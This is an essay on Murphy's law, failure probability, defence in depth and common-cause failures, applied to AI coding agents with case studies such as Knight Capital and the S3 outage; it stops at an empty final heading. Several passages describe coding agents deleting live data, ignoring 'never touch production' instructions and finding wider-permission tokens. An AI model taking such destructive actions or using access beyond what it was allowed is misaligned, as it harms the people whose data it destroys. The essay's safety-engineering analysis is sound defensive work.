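# Murphy's Law in Software: Unguarded Failure Modes, Defence in Depth and AI Coding Agents

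## What does Murphy's law mean for software?

Murphy's law is the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Engineers use it as a design rule: if a system allows a harmful outcome, someone will eventually cause it, so the designer should change the system rather than rely on everyone being careful. In software, a single command may be enough to cause harm, for example by deleting a company's customer records, and that command may now come from a program. Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files to do software work, have already deleted live data.

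### Where the law came from

The usual story of Murphy's law begins at Muroc Army Air Field in California, later Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force ran crash experiments in the late 1940s. John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, wanted to find out how much deceleration a pilot could survive. His team strapped dummies, chimpanzees and Stapp himself to a rocket sled and braked it to a halt in under a second. In 1949 Captain Edward Murphy, an engineer from another base, supplied strain gauges to measure the force on the rider's harness, but they recorded nothing on the test run.

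*The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 1 of 4)*, by the documentary filmmaker Nick T. Spark, tells the story from interviews with surviving witnesses more than fifty years later. The clearest technical explanation came from George Nichols, who managed the project for the contractor Northrop and whose account fills much of Part 2. A technician could wire each gauge in two ways. One measured how far the harness clamps bent, which gave the force of the stop. The other also made a working circuit, but it cancelled out the bending and measured strap tension, which was useless for the purpose. Somebody had wired all four gauges the second way.

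Nichols thought this remarkable luck, since each gauge had an even chance of being right. If the gauges were independent, all four would be wrong only one time in sixteen. A shared cause is more plausible, and Murphy later gave one. In an old radio interview that Spark quotes in Part 4 of *The Fastest Man on Earth*, Murphy said he had made accurate drawings but had not told the builders that the gauges must face only one way.

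The witnesses disagree about most other details. Nichols remembered that a chimpanzee rode the sled and that the gauges arrived already miswired. David Hill, who ran the instruments that collected the data, thought one of his own assistants had fitted the gauges backwards. Murphy remembered Stapp as the rider and six gauges, while FOLDOC's *Murphy's Law* (1998), an entry in an online computing dictionary, gives the number of sensors as sixteen. Nichols said his team coined the law's name after Murphy blamed an assistant with words like "If that guy has any way of making a mistake, he will." Murphy said Stapp coined it. Hill and Nichols recalled that Stapp made the law public at a press conference. In Hill's version, Stapp credited the project's safety record to thinking through every possibility before a test. According to the word history *Murphy's Law* (2022), no researcher has found a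 record of that remark.

The idea is older than the sled. The same history traces it to an 1862 article in the *Economist*, to an engineer's paper on steamships from 1877–78 and to the stage magician Nevil Maskelyne, who wrote in 1908 that at a trick's first public performance "everything that can go wrong will go wrong". Even the name may predate the failed test. Its first certain appearance in print is in a psychological study of May 1951, in which a physicist mentions "Murphy's law" and says he heard it from an architect. A commenter on Language Log's *Which Murphy?* dates that interview to early 1949, before the gauges failed. At least three Murphys have been credited with the law, including the one from the sled test. The same post reproduces a claim for Orlando Murphy, who designed circuits for a secret wartime telephone project, and Weinstock (1957) reported in the newspaper column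 *October 17, 1957* that an aircraft inspector named George B. Murphy had claimed to be the author.

Aviation safety staff were using the law as practical advice by the mid-1950s. World Wide Words' *Murphy's Law* (2003) cites a mechanics' bulletin of May 1955 with a headline about "backward" mechanics. In 1956 the US Navy's safety magazine began a regular column under the heading "If an aircraft part can be installed incorrectly, someone will install it that way." The magazine called that kind of error "a Murphy", and one entry described a jet that caught fire in flight because a mechanic had put a rubber seal against a cover instead of in a groove.

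### Two readings

Nichols disliked the popular wording. He told Spark that the team's version was "If it can happen, it will", and that it made them ask whether the sled would still work if any given part failed. Corinne Purtill's Quartz article, *Murphy's Law is totally misunderstood*, similarly contrasts fatalists, who conclude that effort is pointless because everything fails anyway, with Stapp's engineers, who concluded that they should imagine each failure and plan against it.

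The fatalistic reading is simply false, since most flights land and most commands do what their authors meant. The design reading is a conditional, and the useful word in it is "can". A designer has little power over whether people make mistakes but a good deal of power over which mistakes the system permits. (How soon a permitted mistake will happen is a question of probability, and depends on how many chances it gets.)

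FOLDOC illustrates the advice with a two-pin plug that works only one way round. The manufacturer could make the pins identical and print "THIS WAY UP" on the case, or make the plug asymmetrical so that it fits the socket only in the correct position. Engineers call the second approach mistake-proofing. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the 3.5-inch diskette as an example. The diskette has unequal sides and one cut corner, and the drive blocks it in every orientation but the right one. Users need no training and never notice the mechanism if they insert the disk correctly.

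Labels have worked less well. In July 2013 a Russian Proton rocket crashed at launch because workers had installed three of its rotation sensors wrongly, according to the official inquiry reported in Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013). Each sensor had an arrow that was supposed to point to the top of the rocket, according to AmericaSpace's *Proton Launch Failure Update* (2013). SpaceNews adds that investigators found signs of forced assembly, and that the manufacturer had no inspection procedure that would have caught the error. The shape of the sensors may therefore have made them harder to install wrongly, but it did not prevent the mistake.

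Medicine has gone through the same argument. Feeding tubes and intravenous lines long used the same connector, and staff sometimes joined one to the other, occasionally with fatal results. Some manufacturers added colours and labels, but injuries continued, partly because certain intravenous lines had similar colours. In *Safety Considerations to Mitigate the Risks of Misconnections with Small-bore Connectors* (2015), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, told manufacturers that such markings were not enough on their own and recommended feeding connectors that cannot attach securely to anything else.

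Checks by several people can also fail. A NASA safety bulletin (2011) includes a report from the captain of a small jet who pressed the wrong button on take-off because somebody had installed the control panel upside down. Apart from its lettering, the panel looked the same either way up, and two technicians, an inspector and both pilots had missed the mistake. These reports show that a warning does not make the wrong action impossible, but they all describe things that went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a label or an inspection prevented a mistake.

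Mistake-proofing has two important limits for software. First, it can make things harder for legitimate users. After the new feeding connectors came in, some patients told the FDA that home-blended food did not pass easily through the narrower openings. Second, it works better on slips, where a person intends the right action but does another, than on mistakes, where a person correctly carries out a wrong intention. This is because the designer has to know the correct action in advance. AHRQ takes the distinction between slips and mistakes from the psychologist Donald Norman.

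Some programming errors meet that condition. A 2005 blog post, r6.ca's *Murphy's Law*, gives the example of a program that must call function A before function B. A programmer could document this order in a comment, but the better design makes it impossible to call B first, for instance by having A return an object and making B available only through that object. Programmers lose nothing by this restriction because calling B first is never right.

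Harmful deletions are harder to prevent by design, because programmers need to delete data all the time and the same command can be routine on one database and ruinous on another. Blocking every deletion would prevent the harm but make the system useless, so software needs other defences besides the one-way plug.

### Failure modes and controls

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can go wrong. The Public Health Foundation's *Mistake Proofing* phrases this as the question "What can go wrong?" The answer should be concrete. "A delete command reaches the live database" is specific enough, but "the database is unsafe" is too vague. A control is anything built into a system or its procedures that prevents, detects, limits or undoes a failure. An unguarded failure mode is one that no working control prevents, limits or undoes.

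The example that follows uses three more terms. Production is the live system that customers use. Staging is a copy for testing, where developers can break things without doing much harm. A token is a secret string that lets a program use a service with a particular set of permissions, much as a key card opens some doors in a building. Any person or program with the token can usually do whatever it permits, including those the service's owner did not have in mind.

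Suppose an online shop has a table of customer orders in production and a test copy in staging. A developer means to delete the test copy and types `DROP TABLE orders;`, which removes the whole table, but the window is connected to production. The command is valid, and nothing in it shows which copy the developer meant. Each kind of control would change a different part of what happens next.

| Kind of control | Example | What the shop still loses |
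|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The developer's token carries no permission to delete production tables, so the database returns an error | Nothing |
| Detect | An alarm goes off when the order pages start to fail | All the orders, unless another control saves them |
| Limit | The shop keeps each country's orders in a separate database with its own token | One country's orders |
| Undo | The team restores last night's backup | Orders placed since the backup |

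Detection differs from the other controls because an alarm recovers nothing on its own, so a failure mode with only an alarm against it still counts as unguarded. Detection is useful because it gives people time to use the other controls. If the shop keeps backups for seven days and nobody notices the missing table until the eighth, the last good copy is gone. The definition includes the word "working" because a backup that nobody can restore doesn't guard against anything.

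Prevention is usually the best of the four where possible, and some forms of it are stronger than others. AHRQ ranks devices that physically force the correct action first, then those that shut the process down, then warnings, and last simple sensory cues. A confirmation box that asks "Are you sure?" is a warning, and the developer in the example will click "yes" because they are sure.

The US standards agency NIST (2024) groups the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 under six headings. Four of them (Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) roughly match the four kinds of control here. The match is loosest for "limit". A team can limit damage while responding, for example by revoking a stolen token, but the separate databases in the table limit damage only if someone set them up beforehand.

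### What a coding agent is

The developer in that example typed the command by hand. A coding agent reaches the same database less directly, through a language model and a harness that work in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that executes its commands and applies permission rules.

1. The user types a task, such as "the order test is failing in staging, please fix it".
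2. The harness sends the task to the model, together with a description of the tools the model may use.
3. The model produces text that can include a command, for instance to open a file or query a database.
4. The harness checks the command against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs it.
5. The harness adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next command.

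The last three steps repeat until the model produces a final answer with no command in it. A short task may take a few rounds and a long one may take hundreds, and the user may not read any of the commands.

The model produces only text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. The deletion happens at step 4, when the harness runs the command, and the command can reach whatever the harness has access to. This is usually whatever the developer has access to, because the developer starts the agent from their own account. The agent can then read the same files as the developer, including configuration files, where people often leave tokens. If one of those tokens opens the production database, the agent can open it too. The operating system and the database apply the same checks to a command from the agent as to one the developer typed.

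An agent can fail by a slip, such as mistyping a path or using the wrong database address. It can also fail by a mistake in Norman's sense. For example, the model may conclude that the orders table is corrupt and that deleting it is the fix, then write a command that deletes it. Checking the command for errors will not catch this mistake because the command is written correctly.

A line in the agent's instructions such as "never touch production" is like the label. It may work nearly every time, but if the model produces the delete command anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the harness from running it. A token without permission to delete production tables is closer to the asymmetrical plug, because the database rejects the command regardless of the model's reasoning. This protection lasts only as long as the agent can't find a second token with wider permissions in another file.

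## Why does an unguarded failure eventually happen?

An unguarded failure eventually happens because a small chance, repeated often enough, adds up to a large one. Suppose each delete command a developer runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the live database by mistake. Over 10,000 commands, at least one will probably reach it.

### The arithmetic of repeated chances

Let p be the chance that one action causes the failure, and n the number of actions. It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. One action passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances for any other, two actions both pass safely with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n actions with probability (1 − p)^n. Either every action passes safely or at least one fails, so the chance of at least one failure is

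P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Actions (n) | Average number of failures (n × p) | Chance of at least one failure (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

It is tempting to think that 10,000 tries at one-in-10,000 odds must produce a failure. In fact they produce none 37% of the time, and other runs of the same length make up for it by producing two or more. The chance passes 50% at about 6,900 actions. If p were ten times smaller, it would take ten times as many actions to reach the same risk, so a control that catches nine mistakes out of ten delays the trouble but does not abolish it. (A second control lowers p further, provided the two do not fail together.)

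Only actions that could cause the failure count towards n. If the failure is deleting a table, for example, an agent's file reads do not count.

### When "eventually" is true

If p stays fixed above zero, P approaches 100% as n grows. In practice, the chance of failure changes over time, and the result depends on how it changes. If the actions are independent and no single chance is 100%, failure is certain in the long run only when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit, where p₁ is the chance of failure on the first action, p₂ the chance on the second, and so on.

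The chance of surviving every action is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …, and since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)). If the sum of the failure chances is infinite, the chance of survival is therefore zero. If the sum is finite, the chances still to come must at some point add up to less than 1. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so from that point on there is some possibility of never failing.

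If a team has a 1% chance of losing its database in the first month and improves its system so that the chance halves every month, the monthly chances add up to 2%. The risk over all future time is then just under 2%, so Murphy's law is false for this team. If the chance instead falls to a half of 1% in the second month, a third of 1% in the third, a quarter of 1% in the fourth and so on, the sum grows without limit and the loss is eventually certain. But the team would have to wait far longer than the age of the universe for the risk to reach even 50%. For planning, it is more useful to know how likely a loss is while the system is in use than whether one is eventually certain.

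An unguarded failure may also never happen if the software is used only briefly. A data migration script that the team runs ten times and then discards has about a 0.1% chance of failure at p = 1 in 10,000. But the chance of failure can also rise over time, for example as more people obtain a powerful token or as the engineers who understood a system leave.

### When actions share a cause

Independence is the weaker assumption in software, where many actions can depend on the same file or setting. For example, a server might run 1,000 clean-up jobs each night that all read the database address from one configuration file. If that file holds the wrong address one night in 10,000, each job has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting from the wrong database. If the jobs failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a night would be 9.5%. With the shared file the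 chance is only 0.01%, but when it happens all 1,000 jobs delete from the wrong database on the same night. Both cases average 0.1 wrong deletions a night.

Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one failure. If a counter overflows and crashes the program on every 10,000th record, then processing 10,000 records guarantees a crash. If each record instead had an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash would be 63%. Whatever the dependence, P cannot exceed n × p, so 1,000 actions that each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing have at most a 10% chance of producing a failure.

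The value of p may also differ between systems or tasks. Suppose half of all installations of a program have a flaw that causes a failure once in 5,000 actions, and the other half have no flaw. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but after 10,000 actions only 43% of installations will have failed. That share never rises above 50%, because the other half cannot fail this way.

AI agents show a similar pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes an agent using the model GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate would hide this. Repeating a task that the agent always completes adds little risk, while one attempt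 at a task that it always fails is enough. (Failing a test task usually means producing code that does not work, which is a long way from deleting a database.)

### What a clean record is worth

Teams rarely know p and usually have to infer it from their own experience. Suppose a clean-up script has run N times without harm. A very high failure rate is implausible, because it would almost certainly have shown itself by now. To find where "implausible" begins, statisticians often look for the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

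(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the rule of three. After N clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3/N at 95% confidence.

After 1,000 clean runs, the script could still fail as often as once in every 333 runs. At that rate, the next 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including a failure. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean runs, and to lower it to 1 in a million, they would need three million.

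The figure 3/N is a cautious upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower. An 18th-century formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before the first run, gives a lower estimate of 1/(N + 2) for the chance that the next run fails. Even with this estimate, after 1,000 clean runs the odds of at least one failure in the next 1,000 are roughly even. A team may have good reason to be more optimistic, for instance because it has read the script and found no delete command in it, but that confidence comes from the code, and the clean record adds little to it.

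A clean record is especially weak evidence against rare disasters. Suppose a tool has two versions, one that can never delete live data and one that does so once in 10,000 runs on average. The dangerous version has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 runs without a deletion. If a team initially thought it equally likely to have either version, 1,000 clean runs should raise its confidence that it has the safe one from 50% to only 52.5%. Yet if a deletion would cost the company $2 million, each run of the dangerous version costs $200 on average.

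If 100 teams each ran the dangerous version 1,000 times, about 90 would never see it go wrong. Those 90 might reasonably question the time they spend testing backups. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described where this can lead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept the damage as normal, a process Vaughan called normalization of deviance. In her account, they were mostly following the rules as they understood them, but their idea of an acceptable risk shifted with each flight.

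Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last launch. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with losing a shuttle on about one flight in eight. The launch also took place in colder weather than any before it, and cold made the seals stiffer. The rule of three assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, so a script's clean record in staging is similarly poor evidence about production.

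### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

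Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg, an old feature of the router, once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

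In July 2012 Knight wrote a feature to replace its old Power Peg code and reused the setting that had once switched that code on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the feature to them. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

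The unguarded failure mode was that the router could keep sending orders for a customer order that was already full. Knight had controls at earlier points in the system, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A limit on prices did not apply to these orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which caused those to run Power Peg as well.

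Knight had no trouble for seven years after the 2005 change, but the broken code did not run in that time, so those years were no evidence that it worked. Knight did update its servers repeatedly, and each update was a chance to miss one. Suppose, for illustration, that a technician misses a server once in every 1,000 copies. With eight servers and one update a month, the chance of missing at least one is about 9% in a year and 62% in ten years. Most such errors would do little damage, but the one at Knight coincided with a reused setting and a broken counter. The SEC judged that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event.

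Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added controls to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised it for reacting "narrowly". Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

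### The Amazon S3 outage, February 2017

Unlike the dangerous code at Knight, which had gone unused for years, the dangerous command at Amazon was part of everyday work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, runs S3, a storage service that many websites and other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains how one typing error interrupted S3 on 28 February 2017.

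An S3 employee was investigating a slow billing system and, following an established procedure, ran a command to take a few servers out of service. One input was wrong, so the command removed many more servers than the employee intended. Some supported the index, which records where every object in the region is, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests in the meantime. It returned to normal after a little over four hours.

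Here the unguarded failure mode was a command that removes more servers than a system can lose. S3's engineers had routinely removed servers since the service began, so n was large. The employee made a slip, in Norman's sense, and AWS responded by changing the tool rather than asking people to type more carefully. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. This block is much closer to the asymmetrical plug than a confirmation box would be, and it is possible because the tool can calculate the minimum whatever the employee intended. AWS also began checking its other tools for the same weakness, which Knight had failed to do after its test-data loss.

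Recovery was slow partly because AWS had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years, during which S3 had grown enormously. The software for updating AWS's public status page also depended on S3, so for two hours AWS could not use the page to report which services were down.

### Do people just remember the disasters?

A sceptic might object that Murphy's law is an illusion of memory, because people remember the day the command went to the wrong database and forget the thousands of days when it did not. The Knight and S3 incidents are famous because they were failures. If Knight's update had reached all eight servers, there would have been no official report about it.

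This is a good objection to using such stories as statistics. Nobody can calculate p from them, and a reader of incident reports will probably overestimate how dangerous an ordinary day is. The objection also refutes the popular version of the law, in which things go wrong at the worst moment or more often than they would by chance.

The probability argument still holds because it does not depend on anyone's memory. It requires only enough actions and a chance of failure that is above zero and does not shrink too quickly. An incident report of one real case is enough to prove that the failure is possible. Memory can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, about nine out of ten teams that have taken 1,000 actions will not have had one.

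The argument cannot justify a control for every failure mode. Some have such a small p, or do so little harm, that guarding against them would take more work than it saves.

### How coding agents raise the count

Coding agents increase the number of actions, partly because people can now give them much longer tasks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for a task that a model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure when leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026)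 reported that progress was fast and becoming harder to measure.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

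METR explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. It adds that agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. So n does not rise in proportion to the horizon, but it still rises because longer tasks generally need more commands, more tasks are worth handing over, and one developer can run several agents at once. People also see less of the work when an agent carries out a long task between messages.

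A long horizon also does not show that an agent is safe to leave alone. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even at 98%, a team that gives an agent 50 independent tasks has a 64% chance of at least one failure. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. The rule of three suggests that supporting a claim of 99% success would take about 300 runs without a failure, while METR normally runs each task six times.

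Suppose a developer runs ten commands each working day that could delete something important, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so by mistake. Over a year of 250 working days, the chance of at least one harmful deletion is 22%. If the developer instead uses agents that run 100 such commands a day with the same error rate, the yearly chance rises to 92%, though measured error rates vary widely between models and tasks. Bringing it back to 22% would require an error rate of 1 in 100,000. To confirm that rate from experience alone, the developer would need about 300,000 commands without a harmful deletion, which would take twelve years at this pace.

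## How do layers of protection lower the risk, and when do they fail together?

Layers of protection lower the risk because harm then requires several failures instead of one. Engineers call this defence in depth. Each layer is a control, or a group of controls that work together, against the same failure. For the developer whose agents run 100 risky commands a day, a control that stops nine in ten mistaken deletions would cut the yearly chance of a harmful deletion from 92% to 22%. A second control of the same quality would cut it to 2.5% if the two failed independently, but software layers often fail together.

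### From trenches to reactors

Soldiers used defence in depth before engineers did. In *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the name to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches to prevent a breakthrough at the front line. In a longer history from 2016, the NRC describes the idea as much older, a way of slowing an attacker with several lines of defence instead of relying on a single strong one.

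The people responsible for the first plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, borrowed military language during the Second World War. They feared a violent release of radiation, so they set up "lines of defense" that included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. If the backup shutdown system failed, they had another, the "last ditch" device, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, in connection with plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

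*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), a 1996 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels of defence, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The last column of this table adds a rough counterpart for the online shop and its table of orders.

| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Main means | Counterpart for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
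| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation | The agent's token cannot delete production tables |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance | The database pauses any unusually large deletion and alerts someone |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Deleted orders stay recoverable for a week |
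| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management | The team restores a backup |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response | The shop rebuilds lost orders from payment records and tells its customers |

The IAEA prioritises prevention because a plant generally performs worse once it leaves normal conditions, which makes later measures less predictable. It also warns that having several levels does not justify running a plant without one of them. A software team breaks that rule if it gives an agent full access to production because it has a backup. The IAEA still uses the five levels to assess plants, as in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

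Security engineers apply the same idea to computers. An intruder who gets past a company's firewall still faces a login, and the account behind that login may give access to only a few files. Unlike fires and typing errors, though, intruders look for weaknesses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that a security system has to withstand intelligent people who may think of an attack its designers did not. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* adds that physical barriers are not independent layers, since detecting or delaying an intruder is useful only if somebody then responds. Similarly, three software alarms that all page one engineer are not independent, because they all rely on that engineer to respond.

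### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, and unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

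The psychologist James Reason attributed the holes in layers of protection to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. They can make errors more likely, for instance through understaffing, or create lasting weaknesses, such as alarms that nobody trusts. They may be present for years before they contribute to an accident. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because a team can find and fix them before an accident, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

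At Knight Capital, the technician who missed the eighth server committed the active failure. The latent conditions included the lack of a required check and broken code that had been on the servers for seven years. The accident was therefore less of a coincidence than the picture of drifting holes suggests.

Reason also observed that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. This makes a second reviewer a weaker safeguard, since two engineers who check a change late on a Friday, using the same misleading summary, may well overlook the same problem.

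### What independence is worth

Suppose a permission rule misses 1 mistaken deletion in 100, and so does a human reviewer. Of 10,000 mistaken deletions, about 100 get past the rule. If those 100 are no harder to spot than the rest, the reviewer misses one of them. The two layers together therefore miss 1 in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Independence also makes a low failure rate much easier to demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing that a single control misses no more than 1 case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. Two independent layers that each miss 1 in 100 achieve the same combined rate, and testing each layer takes only about 300 trials. According to the IAEA, independent levels of protection in a reactor allow each component to be only moderately reliable, so engineers can observe how often it fails.

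Aviation depends heavily on this reasoning. According to Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the US aviation regulator expects safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Nobody can run a test for that long, so engineers measure the parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. The result is valid only if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify that assumption for software at such extreme levels of reliability.

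A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several layers at once. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to 1975. One simple way to include them is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that a layer misses a mistake, and let β (beta) be the share of its misses that come from a cause common to both layers. Then

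joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared causes, which defeat both layers together. The second covers the remaining misses, which still have to coincide by chance. If q is 1 in 100 and a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

This is about 1 in 925, roughly eleven times as high as 1 in 10,000. The next table shows the joint miss rate for other values of β, and for three layers if the shared cause defeats all three.

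| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If each layer misses 1 fault in 100 and the layers fail independently, adding a third layer to two makes the system a hundred times safer. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from causes that all the layers share, a third layer hardly helps, because those causes alone produce 1 miss in 1,000 however many similar layers are added. Halving the shared portion to 5% would help more, lowering the miss rate of two layers to about 1 in 1,700.

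In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and that adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually helps little. The one-tenth figure is a rule of thumb for redundant systems in general. Two particular software controls may have a much smaller share of their failures in common, or nearly all of them.

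### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by people working separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions contain different errors, the correct answers should outnumber a wrong one.

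In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, a program that had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and eighteen from California.

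The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Of the 27 versions, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

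The shared errors that the researchers examined first all occurred at more than one university, so the students had not copied each other but had misunderstood the same things. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

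A second version can still lower the risk. Some railway signals in Sweden ran on two programs and turned red if the programs disagreed, so a failure in only one program was safe. The published counts from the experiment imply that a randomly chosen version failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were therefore about 54 times rarer than single failures, but if the versions had failed independently, a joint failure would have occurred less than once in two million tests.

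The experiment covered one problem and short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs and showed only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

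Cost was the other obstacle, since writing a program three times costs roughly three times as much. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have begun experimenting with generating many of them, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But 27 versions from one model may well share more errors than the students' programs did, because different people wrote those.

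### What software layers have in common

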